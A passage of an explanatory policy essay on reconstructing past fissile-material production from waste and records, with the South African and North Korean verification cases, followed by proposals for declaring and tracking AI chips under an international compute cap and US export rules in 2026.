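| Age of the waste | 10 years | 30 years |
| Burn-up (megawatt-days per kg of fuel) | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Plutonium-239 in the plutonium | 92% | 96% |
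| Share of the mixed waste | 40% | 60% |

Calculating the waste from a known history is straightforward, but the inspectors have to work backwards. A computer proposes values for the five numbers, simulates the waste they would produce, and compares the result with the samples. It repeats this 40,000 times and concentrates on the histories that fit best. The calculation follows Bayes' theorem:

p(history | waste) ∝ p(waste | history) × p(history)

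The left side is the probability of a particular history, given the waste that inspectors measured. The first term on the right is the probability of measuring that waste if the history were true. The last term, the prior, expresses what the inspectors believed beforehand, and it incorporates the state's declaration.

Göttsche simulated one of the American production reactors at Savannah River and used five isotopes, each with a measurement error of 5 per cent. In the first run, the inspectors ignored the declaration and allowed burn-ups of up to 3 and ages of up to 50 years. In the second, they assumed the declared campaign had a burn-up between 1.7 and 1.9 and took place 9 to 11 years ago.

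Both runs recovered the two campaigns correctly. In the second, the uncertainty about the undeclared campaign was roughly 30 to 50 per cent smaller. A partly true declaration can therefore help inspectors find what it omits, because knowing what one batch contributed to the mixture leaves fewer possible explanations for the rest. In principle, they could also estimate the size of the hidden campaign. If 40 per cent of the waste came from declared fuel, the state must have processed one and a half times as much fuel in secret as it declared.

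The result is promising, and clearly better than inspectors could achieve with the few isotopes the IAEA sampled in North Korea in the early 1990s. But the waste was simulated, and the inspectors knew the reactor design and that there had been two campaigns, whereas real programmes ran many campaigns over decades. The method would also find nothing if the state had put the secret waste in a separate, hidden tank. Göttsche called the work a feasibility study, and thought the methods of nuclear archaeology would plausibly need at least another decade of development and testing.

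Researchers are still working on the backward calculation. *Nuclear archaeology with normalizing flows* (Unruh and Göttsche, 2026) uses a form of machine learning that represents complicated probability distributions. But better computation will not supply missing evidence. Kretzschmar, Ostermann and Rademacher, writing in a German peace-research journal in 2026, expect significant uncertainty to remain because information is missing and the programmes were complex and ran for decades. They argue that what inspectors fail to learn depends on institutions and working practices as well as on technology. The British 30-year rule is an example of an institutional limit.

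### Preserving records without disclosing them

Governments have a legitimate reason to keep early records secret. The Ministry of Defence warned that technical information from the first years of a weapons programme is particularly useful to anyone trying to build a simple bomb. But auditors need records from those same years to explain the largest gaps.

A state could preserve the papers and publish only a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly recover the contents from the string. Reistad and colleagues published a 128-character hash of their JEEP II detector file. Anyone who receives the file in 2050 can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the file since 2021.

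This would be cheap, and it would stop a state from adjusting its records later to suit new measurement methods. But a hash cannot show that the original file was accurate. A state could also prepare two versions of a logbook, publish hashes of both, and later reveal whichever was more convenient. To prevent this, the state would have to publish an index with exactly one hash for each reactor and period. For short files with guessable contents, such as a single production figure, it would also need to add random characters before computing the hash. Otherwise, outsiders could try every plausible number until one matched.

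Outsiders have good reason to want such protection for secret archives. The UK Ministry of Defence has withdrawn historic files on the nuclear weapons programme from public access while it assesses them, according to its *Review of nuclear archive records*. The National Archives, which holds the files, says departments do not have to give a reason for recalling them. Declassified UK reports that the review covers 100,000 files on radioactive material, of which about 67,000 had been returned by 2021. Nothing suggests that the ministry has changed any of them, but published hashes would let historians check the returned files for themselves.

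The most urgent step that the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends is interviewing the people who ran the plants, because nothing can replace them. States should also suspend the routine destruction of records now and copy charts before the ink fades. Waste needs sampling before an operator mixes or buries it, starting with old waste because its europium-154 is nearly gone. Standing graphite cores, stored tails and well-kept archives can wait for decades if somebody looks after them.

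A government could do all of this in secret and still meet most of the need for evidence. But this would not build confidence early, and other governments would have to trust that the records were being preserved. A government with something to hide doesn't need to forge a logbook if it can wait for the retention period to end and then destroy it, so other states have good reason to ask for an index and hashes long before they ask for the records.

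## Two completeness checks: South Africa and North Korea

When IAEA inspectors arrived in South Africa in 1991, they found that staff at the country's enrichment plants had kept 15 years of operating records, even though the staff's own rules required them to throw old records away. Demetrius Perricos, who led inspections there, says in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American national laboratory PNNL, that inspectors could assess whether the country's declaration was complete only because the staff had kept these records.

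South Africa is the only state that has built nuclear weapons, dismantled them all and opened the programme to inspection, so it is the best available test of whether inspectors can establish completeness. The IAEA checked North Korea's declaration at almost the same time. North Korea had probably made much less material than South Africa, but inspectors could show only that it had made more than it declared.

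### What South Africa declared in 1991

South Africa enriched uranium at Valindaba, near Pretoria. A pilot plant there, the Y-Plant, made HEU from 1978 to 1989, and a larger plant made low-enriched fuel for power reactors. By 1989 the country had six weapons, each containing 55 kg of HEU. President F. W. de Klerk then ended the programme, and workers dismantled the weapons, melted the HEU into ingots and locked them in a vault.

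In September 1991 South Africa concluded a safeguards agreement and submitted its initial report. It declared the ingots, several hundred kilograms in all, but did not say that they had come from weapons. Olli Heinonen, who later headed the IAEA's safeguards department, writes in his chapter of Sokolski's *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* (2014) that the report also left out the plants that had turned the HEU into metal and weapon components.

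The IAEA's General Conference asked the Director General to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. A year later, the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported "no evidence" that the list of facilities or the inventory of material was incomplete, although South Africa had not disclosed the places where it built its nuclear weapons.

De Klerk disclosed the weapons programme in March 1993. Perricos says the inspectors would otherwise have had to raise it themselves, because South Africa could not have needed so much HEU for its one research reactor. They may well have suspected a weapons programme, but their 1992 report contained no hint of it. South Africa had declared the HEU but concealed its purpose, which a check on quantities alone would not necessarily have exposed.

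### The uranium in the tails

To find out whether the vault held all the HEU, inspectors calculated how much the Y-Plant should have produced. Enrichment separates uranium-235 without creating or destroying it, so:

U-235 in the product = U-235 in the feed − U-235 in the tails − U-235 in waste and equipment

An enrichment specialist on the team reconstructed the plant's operations from its records with a hand calculator. South Africa kept the records but let the inspectors take samples of the documents. Agencies in several countries, including the FBI, tested the samples and confirmed the dates. The specialist never doubted the records, because he came to recognise individual operators' habits and did not think anyone could fake them.

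The calculations for both enrichment plants left a substantial amount of uranium-235 unaccounted for. The operators had measured the HEU precisely, but they thought depleted uranium had little value, so they had not accurately weighed or analysed the tails, which filled about 600 cylinders. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the Y-Plant's tails contained far more uranium-235 than its HEU did.

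South Africa put the quantity of tails at 370,643 kg. An error of 0.01 percentage points in their average uranium-235 content would change the calculated amount of uranium-235 in the product by 37 kg. That is enough for 41 kg of HEU at 90 per cent enrichment, or nearly three weapon-equivalents.

The actual uncertainty was much larger. South Africa estimated that the standard error in the tails measurement was 15.6 per cent. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* reports a resulting uncertainty of 526 kg in the amount of uranium-235 that went into HEU. This figure is probably two standard errors, because 15.6 per cent of the uranium-235 in the tails would have been only about 410 kg even if the tails had been as rich as natural uranium.

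If so, one standard error was 263 kg. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and a 95 per cent chance of detection, the smallest hidden stock inspectors could find would have been about 865 kg of uranium-235. The American physicist Thomas Cochran estimated that South Africa's entire stock was 731 kg of HEU, containing about 660 kg of uranium-235. At this stage, the calculation could have missed a hidden stock as large as the declared one.

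The discrepancy was less than a fifth of the 526 kg, or at most about 105 kg of uranium-235. That upper limit would still have been enough for two more weapons of South Africa's design, or nearly eight weapon-equivalents.

After the disclosure, South Africa gave the inspectors more records, including reports on chemical losses specific to the Y-Plant's gas mixture and building materials. With these records, the inspectors could attribute the remaining gap to ordinary losses. The larger plant was harder to check because it was still running, and its managers would not stop production to drain equipment for measurement. The IAEA was still checking that plant's low-enriched uranium after it had reached its conclusion on HEU.

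The inspectors also used evidence that did not depend on measuring uranium. To make uranium metal, a plant usually reacts a uranium compound with calcium or magnesium, which ends up in the slag. Heinonen explains that the amount of slag and its calcium or magnesium content should match the amount of metal declared. A state that understated its metal production would therefore also have to explain or hide the extra slag.

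### "No indications" that anything was missing

In its September 1993 report, the IAEA said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium-235 in the Y-Plant's products and tails was consistent with the feed. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) reported "no indications to suggest that the initial inventory was incomplete". Neither statement amounts to a finding that the inventory was complete. The IAEA had to be this cautious in 1993 because it could not strictly rule out that South Africa had made more HEU than it declared.

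The evidence improved once the tails and waste were measured. In the early 1990s, inspectors had made only a rough estimate of the uranium in thousands of waste drums on a hillside. The drums at the back were hard to reach for random sampling, and there were cobras and pythons among them. Staff later opened the drums, recorded their contents and measured the uranium with scanners. Heinonen says that the dismantling, decontamination and waste measurements took well over a decade. South Africa received the IAEA's broader conclusion only in 2010, 19 years after its initial report.

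In an account published by SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, a participant in the inspections calls the accounting complicated but well within the IAEA's capability. Jodi Lieberman, in another chapter of the 2014 volume, is much less satisfied, pointing out that before the disclosure South African employees had orders to give the inspectors cover stories, and that former staff later signed secrecy agreements linked to their severance pay. Neither South Africa nor the IAEA has published how much HEU the country made.

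Her suggestion that the Y-Plant could have made enough HEU for another five weapons is weaker. It relies on an estimate that the plant could have made about 1,000 kg if it had produced only weapons material, but it also made reactor fuel. She also asks whether the poor tails records could have been a deliberate trick. This is possible, but measuring the tails later would have defeated it.

The lack of published figures is a more serious problem, because other governments cannot repeat the calculation and have to trust the IAEA's judgement. In 1992, American agencies disagreed about South Africa even with access to intelligence. The CIA questioned whether the declaration was complete, while the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence was ambiguous and that poor record-keeping could explain it. Both wrote before the disclosure and the later measurements of the waste.

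Nobody can now fully repeat the check on the weapons side either. South Africa had destroyed at least 12,000 documents before the disclosure. Perricos and a colleague spent about four days comparing surviving weapon parts with the remaining records, and the inspectors then helped truck those records into the desert and burn them. They had good reason to, since the papers could have helped someone rebuild the weapons, but burning similar records in a larger programme could destroy evidence needed to check production. Inspectors would have to separate design documents from production records before agreeing to burn anything.

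### North Korea's 84 grams

North Korea submitted its initial report in 1992. It declared that it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, when it separated 84 grams of plutonium from damaged rods. The rods came from a small graphite reactor at Yongbyon, which North Korea had finished building in 1986. According to the declaration, the rest of the first fuel load was still in the reactor.

Inspectors sampled both the separated plutonium and the liquid waste from reprocessing. If the two had come from the same fuel, the small amount of plutonium left in the waste would have had the same isotopic composition as the declared product. Plutonium-240 made up 2.4 per cent of the product but only about 2.25 per cent of the plutonium in the waste. Its share rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor, so the waste must have included plutonium from fuel that had spent less time there.

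This was enough to show that the declaration was incomplete, but not to show by how much. Suppose that all the waste was evenly mixed, and that every gram of separated plutonium left the same trace in it. The amount withheld then depends on how much plutonium-240 the undeclared plutonium contained:

| Plutonium-240 in the undeclared plutonium | Undeclared plutonium for each gram declared | Total undeclared |
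|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0.6 g | 50 g |
| 2.2% | 3 g | 250 g |
| 2.24% | 15 g | 1.3 kg |
| 2.247% | 50 g | 4.2 kg |

A waste measurement of "about 2.25 per cent" cannot distinguish about 1 kg of plutonium from more than 4 kg, which is enough for a weapon, because the two amounts correspond to percentages less than one-hundredth of a point apart. The IAEA nevertheless concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms of undeclared plutonium, presumably because it also considered how much the country's reactors could have made. The plutonium could have come from more of the Yongbyon reactor's fuel, a Soviet-supplied research reactor, or both.

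North Korea's most obvious opportunity to remove more fuel was in 1989, when the Yongbyon reactor shut down for the first time, for 70 to 100 days. It may have replaced some or all of the core then. *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) uses an estimated burn-up of 0.185 megawatt-days per kilogram for a full core removed that year. A core with about 50 tonnes of fuel would then have contained about 8 kg of plutonium, based on the 0.9 grams per megawatt-day that the paper's totals imply. This is two weapon-equivalents and 100 times the declared amount.

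To resolve the question, the IAEA asked for more information and for access to two additional sites. In February 1993 its board called this access "essential and urgent". North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had diverted no material, and reported the country to the UN Security Council.

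North Korea unloaded the reactor in 1994 and reprocessed that fuel in 2003, so inspectors can no longer examine the rods to see how long they had been in the core. Even an accurate average burn-up for the whole load might not have shown when the fuel went in, because the estimates overlap. They are 0.6 to 0.7 megawatt-days per kilogram if the fuel had been there since 1986, and 0.5 to 0.7 if it went in after the 1989 shutdown.

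### What the waste could still reveal

Jung and colleagues asked whether inspectors could still find out what happened in 1989 by sampling the reprocessing waste. They assumed that a single tank contained the waste from every core the reactor had discharged up to 2018. The tank would hold waste from five cores if the first core had stayed in until 1994, and from six if North Korea had replaced it in 1989.

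They simulated the waste for both histories and worked backwards from eight isotope ratios, each with a 5 per cent error. The calculation could usually recover each core's burn-up if it started from a wide range of possible values. It could not recover when each core had left the reactor. If it started from the narrower ranges that analysts can already estimate, it added little information about individual cores.

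The method was better at exposing false information. When the team entered burn-up ranges that were too high, the results clustered near the lower limits. Inspectors who saw this pattern would know that a declared burn-up was probably too high and could ask the state to explain it.

It could also distinguish between five discharges and six. The team tried to fit both histories to each simulated sample, scoring each by how well it predicted isotope ratios left out of the fit. The correct history scored higher both times. This could settle whether North Korea replaced the core in 1989, but it would improve the estimate of total plutonium only slightly:

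| | Estimated plutonium from the reactor up to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Before sampling the waste | 81 ± 3 kg |
| After sampling, if the first core stayed in until 1994 | 79 ± 2 kg |
| After sampling, if North Korea replaced it in 1989 | 83 ± 3 kg |

(The last two totals differ by less than 8 kg because fuel loaded in 1989 would have had less time in the reactor by 1994.)

These results are encouraging, but they come entirely from simulations. The team ignored the Soviet-supplied reactor and considered only full-core discharges, though North Korea might have removed part of the core. As in the earlier mixed-waste example, the method would miss any waste kept in a separate tank, and the IAEA never got into the two sites it asked to see in 1993. Jung and colleagues say others should test the method on reactors with known histories, and that inspectors could compare its results with an independent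 estimate from the reactor's graphite.

A new North Korean declaration would also have to cover much more than this reactor, because the country has since made HEU. An estimate of how much uranium it has mined could put an upper limit on how much HEU and plutonium it has made. But *Methods for Refining Estimates of Cumulative DPRK Uranium Production* (von Hippel, 2019) calculated from mining capacity that the country could have produced between 200 and 7,000 tonnes of uranium. The quality of the ore is one of the largest unknowns, and inspectors would probably have to visit the mines and take samples to narrow the range.

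### Output, records and cooperation

South Africa had made far more weapons material than North Korea probably had by 1992, and over a longer period, yet the IAEA got a much better answer there:

| | South Africa | North Korea in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | About 731 kg of HEU, or 49 weapon-equivalents | 84 g of plutonium declared, and perhaps 8 kg more, or 2 weapon-equivalents |
| Age of the main plant | HEU production from 1978 to 1989 | Reactor completed in 1986 |
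| Records | 15 years of detailed operating records, but poor measurements of tails | No account that explained the samples |
| Access | Any time and any place, with a reason | Two sites refused |
| Result | No sign of missing HEU, after many years of measurement | Declaration incomplete, amount unknown |

Output and age therefore can't explain the difference. The cases differ in both records and cooperation, so they can't show which mattered more. North Korea might have had excellent records that it didn't want to share. In South Africa, records and cooperation depended on each other, because the inspectors needed the records to reconstruct production and the former staff to explain how the plants worked.

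States also cooperate partly because they have little to hide. South Africa had already given up its weapons and put the HEU where inspectors could weigh it. Opening the two sites might have confirmed that North Korea was keeping plutonium. Other governments can reasonably treat a refusal as a warning, but cooperation is weaker evidence of honesty, since South Africa gave inspectors access to its enrichment records while still lying to them about the weapons.

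In a small programme, inspectors have fewer plants and documents to check, but one concealed operation can involve much more material than the state declared in total, as the 1989 core would have in North Korea. Inspectors disproved the declaration there with just one pair of inconsistent samples, but to measure what was missing, they would have needed to know the history of every batch of fuel.

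### Applying the results to the United States and Russia

The South African account was unusually simple. The country says it never tested a weapon, and it had no nuclear submarines, so inspectors did not have to estimate how much material it had used for either. It had made HEU at only one main plant and had removed the HEU from all its weapons before the check began. The United States has used material for both tests and submarines, and much of what remains is inside weapons that inspectors cannot open. Russia has most of the same complications and has published far less than the United States.

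The American HEU account balances much better than South Africa's in percentage terms. Its gap is 0.4 per cent of the measured stock, while South Africa's early discrepancy could have been as much as 16 per cent of the uranium-235 in Cochran's estimate. But the American gap is 3.2 tonnes, about 30 times as large in absolute terms, so an explanation that could account for 100 kg in South Africa would leave most of the American gap unexplained.

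The tails problem would also be larger for the United States. South Africa had about 500 tonnes of tails for every tonne of HEU, although some came from making reactor fuel. At the same ratio, the 1,045 tonnes of HEU that the United States produced would have left about 530,000 tonnes of tails. If measurements of the uranium-235 content of those tails were all off by 0.01 percentage points in the same direction, the error would amount to more than 50 tonnes of uranium-235, or well over 3,000 weapon-equivalents. The United States may have measured its tails better than South Africa did, but inspectors would have to confirm this for several plants and decades of operation.

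The comparison that exposed North Korea would be less sensitive in a large programme. Suppose a state declared 100 tonnes of plutonium with an average of 6 per cent plutonium-240, and hid another 100 kg with 2 per cent. If all the waste were mixed, the hidden plutonium would lower the average only from 6 to 5.996 per cent. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting it if they could sample old tanks separately and match each to particular years of production.

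Even a cooperative government might not know where all its fissile material is. According to Sokolski, somebody stole at least 100 kg of weapon-grade uranium from an American defence contractor in the 1960s, and it helped to supply Israel's weapons programme. Charles Ferguson, in the same volume, describes the theft only as alleged. If it happened, the United States could have declared all the material it knew about and still not known where nearly seven weapon-equivalents had gone.

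The inspectors' methods would still be useful in both countries, but Lieberman doubts that the level of confidence other governments accepted for South Africa in 1993 would be enough for a world giving up nuclear weapons. The later measurements strengthen the evidence that South Africa's declaration was complete, but they were not finished until 2010, even though the country had made less than a tonne of HEU and had no weapons left to protect.

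## Proposals to declare AI chips before a cap on computing power

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power used to train AI systems, or on the chips that supply it. The amount of computing in a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Inspectors would need a count of existing chips to enforce a cap, because a country could train another system on chips it had never declared.

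Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans. The limit is so low that a small number of hidden chips could be enough to exceed it. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the draft would allow.

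An Nvidia H100, the chip that serves as the unit for H100-equivalents, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. A server with eight of them draws about 10 kilowatts. If a training run achieves half the chips' top speed, hidden stocks of different sizes compare like this:

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 kW |
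| 1,000 | 12 days | 1.25 MW |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12.5 MW |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 125 MW |

### The chip balance

The account for a country's chips would be:

Chips held = made + imported − exported − failed or scrapped

An account of AI chips has the same form as one for fissile material. Few countries make advanced AI chips, so most countries' domestic production is close to zero and they import nearly all their chips.

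A declaration of chips is correct if every chip it lists exists, is the model stated and is where the state says it is. Inspectors can check this by visiting data centres, counting the chips and reading their serial numbers, which would stop a state from showing them the same chips at two sites. The declaration is complete if the state has no undeclared chips, whether in an undeclared data centre, a hidden room in a declared one, a warehouse or many small sites.

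Suppose a country has imported 120,000 H100s, exported 10,000 and scrapped 4,000. It holds 106,000, but it declares 105,000 and claims to have scrapped 5,000. The declared account balances, and the hidden 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's limit in 12 days. A state could similarly hide HEU by exaggerating its waste. But a chip that no longer works can still be identified by its serial number, so a treaty could require owners to keep it until inspectors had read the number and watched someone shred the chip. For chips scrapped before the treaty, inspectors would probably have only paperwork.

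Inspectors could also start from the manufacturer's list of serial numbers, pick some at random and ask the country to produce each chip or explain where it went. If a fraction f of the chips on the list is hidden, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In the example, the hidden fraction f is 0.8 per cent, and a sample of about 360 chips would include at least one hidden chip 95 per cent of the time. The required sample size depends on f and hardly at all on the total number of chips. No comparable check exists for plutonium, which has no serial numbers.

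Inspectors may not recognise a hidden chip in the sample, however. On average the 360 would include 30 exported chips, 12 that the country really scrapped and 3 that it hid. Inspectors could trace the exports through the buyers, but they could tell the hidden chips from the scrapped ones only if the country had kept the dead chips or some proof that it destroyed them. The manufacturer's list also has to be complete. A country with its own chip factories could leave some production off the list, so inspectors would need to monitor the factories too.

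A treaty would have to specify whose chips to count. One company can own a chip, another can house it, and a third can rent it from another country. If each state counted only the chips on its own territory, a state could train a system abroad without declaring the chips it used.

### Starting with an incomplete register

The idea of registering chips goes back at least to 2023, when the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model. He proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors can check the run later. Authorities would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips, which in effect requires a register of who owns which chips.

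In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford, drew on nuclear treaties to assess whether states would accept inspections of this kind. Baker concluded that they plausibly could after much preparation. This would involve technical work on checking chips without exposing secrets, and an "initial, incomplete verification system" whose legal powers and precedents would let states close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

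Nuclear history gives this some support. According to Baker, all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspections first covered only research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a state, and the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

But a register that recorded only what owners chose to report would miss any chips they left out, just as IAEA inspections missed undeclared nuclear work before the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. It might still be useful, because Baker wants the first system to include the authority to extend it, but the extension might come only after a scandal, as it did for the IAEA.

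In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a two-step procedure. Authorities first locate the chips at some starting point, either through owners' reports and inspections or by monitoring the factories. This step amounts to a baseline declaration, though the paper doesn't call it one. Authorities then keep the chips under watch.

Inspectors with access to the data centres could begin at once by counting chips and installing cameras to show that none are removed. Alternatively, chips could report their own location. A chip holds a secret cryptographic key that proves its identity, and it answers signals from several servers at known positions. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,000 km from the server.

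With remote checks, a government wouldn't have to admit inspectors and might reveal only a chip's general location. But anyone who extracted the chip's key could make it appear to be somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering first. A chip that doesn't answer could be broken, unplugged or in a hidden data centre that has been disconnected from the network.

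### Looking for chips that nobody declared

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts its framework from the IAEA's, including the distinction between correct and complete declarations. It treats the absence of hidden chip collections as a separate goal from checking how declared chips are used. That goal covers undeclared chips both inside known data centres and at separate sites, including chips spread across many locations if one organisation controls them.

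The separation matters because a cheating state will choose the route inspectors are least likely to detect. Perfect monitoring of declared data centres would therefore add little if a state could easily keep another one secret. A state could also combine a modest hidden stock with some undeclared use of declared chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check below the overall limit, for instance at half of it.

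They identify several methods that could each, if it worked well enough, deal with hidden chips:

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Locked chips or sealed servers | Hidden chips refuse to run without permission | Existing chips probably have no sufficiently secure lock |
| Chain of custody | Inspectors trace random samples of chips from the factory to destruction | Many chips left the factory before tracking began |
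| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a hidden site confidentially, perhaps for a reward | The state may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings |

If chips were locked so that they ran only with permission, inspectors would not need to find every chip, since a hidden one would be useless. But they would first have to find the chip factories, and perhaps older data centres, to make sure no unlocked chips remained. Whoever controls the permissions could also shut down another country's computers. The main defence against this would be to require several parties to approve any shutdown.

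Chain of custody is the method most similar to the chip balance. Inspectors would use cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers to verify where sampled chips are and who owns them. This could work even if a state spread its chips over many small sites.

The methods that rely on people need no new technology, so governments could use them soonest. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 in 2023, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. But a state needs far fewer people to keep chips in a warehouse than to train a model on them, so whistleblowers are more likely to reveal a secret project than a secret reserve of chips. AI systems that take over engineering work could also reduce the number of people who know about either.

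Baker and colleagues give only a supporting role to satellite images, news reports, suppliers' documents and inspections of suspect sites, because a determined state could evade them, for example by building a data centre underground or underwater. Few companies have experience with underwater data centres, though, so hiring one would create new witnesses. To guard against hidden rooms in declared buildings, they suggest that inspectors check a facility's design during construction, as the IAEA does.

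They also favour tracking chips over searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart would track data centres too, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable. Developers are getting better at training one model across several data centres, so a state could do without a single large site that satellites might notice. Chips also come through a narrow supply chain that authorities can monitor. Tracking chips seems right for a baseline, since accounting for buildings would not show how many chips were missing.

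### A limit of 16 chips

MIRI's draft would go further than a register by banning any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. That many chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, above which the draft would require approval for a training run, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where it would ban training runs.

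The police and intelligence agencies of member states would use several kinds of evidence to find existing chips. Owners would have to declare their chips, and the agencies would check those declarations by tracking the supply chain. Manufacturers' and distributors' sales records show who bought chips and roughly how many each buyer should report. A buyer who reported fewer would have to account for the rest.

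Electricity records could then reveal large users who had reported nothing. A site with 10,000 H100s needs at least 12.5 megawatts, so it would be hard to pass off as an ordinary warehouse. The method would miss small sites, since sixteen H100s draw 20 kilowatts, less than a single fast charger for electric cars. It also fails if a site has its own generator, or if the chips are switched off and kept for later use.

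Satellite images have similar limits. They can show new buildings, cooling equipment and, in infrared, waste heat, but they can't show whether the machines inside contain AI chips. A small cluster in an office wouldn't show up at all. Authorities would therefore use power data and images mainly to choose where to send inspectors. The draft also provides for challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a particular site, and for whistleblowers, who might report such a site.

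Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a similar design based on a database of 33 arms-control treaties. Continuous monitoring of power grids and chip exports would come first, and inspectors would then visit sites with unusual data. They want some inspections to start automatically because states have not demanded challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful ally. Automatic inspections would help with large anomalies, but a trigger sensitive enough to detect a 20-kilowatt anomaly would presumably go off all the time.

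MIRI's limit of 16 chips depends heavily on sales records and informants. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for collections of thousands of chips, and suggest that a threshold in the hundreds of thousands may be more practical. MIRI chose a low limit partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same chips. A developer with 1,000 hidden chips could reach the amount of training MIRI would ban in 12 days, so a treaty that tolerated such a stock would have to set the ban at a much higher level to be enforceable.

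### How much of the nuclear argument carries over

In 2023, Baker argued for starting early mainly for political and legal reasons. States that have accepted limited inspections have the laws and precedents to accept more, and have learnt whether the costs and risks are tolerable. This resembles the nuclear argument that confidence takes years to build, but Baker meant confidence in an inspection system more than in one state's figures.

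Scher and colleagues warn more directly against delay. They argue that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips will spread to more places, more companies will learn to make them, and AI will speed up its own development. They worry mostly that future chips will be harder to control, whereas the nuclear argument is about the history of material that states have already made.

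Scher and Thiergart list the tracking of existing chips among the measures whose development must start early. Baker and colleagues say chips already sold would be a challenge for chain-of-custody checks, but think inspectors could perhaps retroactively establish the location and ownership of many of them.

None of these works bases its main argument on the loss of old invoices, shipping papers or staff memories. The claim that states must declare their chips now because the evidence is disappearing is an inference from the nuclear case. It is reasonable only if sellers discard their records before a treaty is in place and the chips in those records are still worth hiding by then.

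### Reporting rules in late 2026

The United States has begun to require some of the information needed for a chip balance. The newest requirements come from a rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency in the Commerce Department. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027.

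The BIS interim final rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), recipients with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. These reports could help to document the five countries' chip imports, but they aren't a register of the chips in any of them.

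A second licence requirement applies worldwide to chips for data centres that give companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries remote access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. These records provide evidence about who uses chips abroad, which a count of chips by territory would miss.

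The same rule formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, which might have produced a much fuller record of exports.

Part 762 of the American export regulations has long generally required companies to keep export records for five years. Under that rule, a company that exported H100s in early 2023 could discard the paperwork in early 2028. British companies had to keep their early HEU records for 30 years, but many were gone when the government needed them. Nvidia and its largest customers may well keep sales data for longer than five years, but a distributor that closes down probably won't. The five-year rule also doesn't cover sales inside the United States.

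Licences are a poor substitute for shipping records. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. An analyst who counted approved chips as imports would have overstated China's stock by all of those chips.

A requirement to verify where chips are has been proposed in Congress but is not yet law. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips before export, starting within 180 days of enactment. It would also require manufacturers to report credible signs that chips had been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and in November lawmakers were trying to add parts of it to the annual defence bill. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas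 cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. Both measures concern chips abroad, so neither would count those in American data centres.

Malaysia may go further. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. If the government carries this out, it can compare the two figures, much as the treaty proposals recommend.

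An international declaration is further off. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) considers a less ambitious bargain. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, and a joint body would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories. Daley presents this bargain as hypothetical, and it makes sense only if neither country expects a small lead in AI to become permanent.

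### Secrecy, military sites and cost

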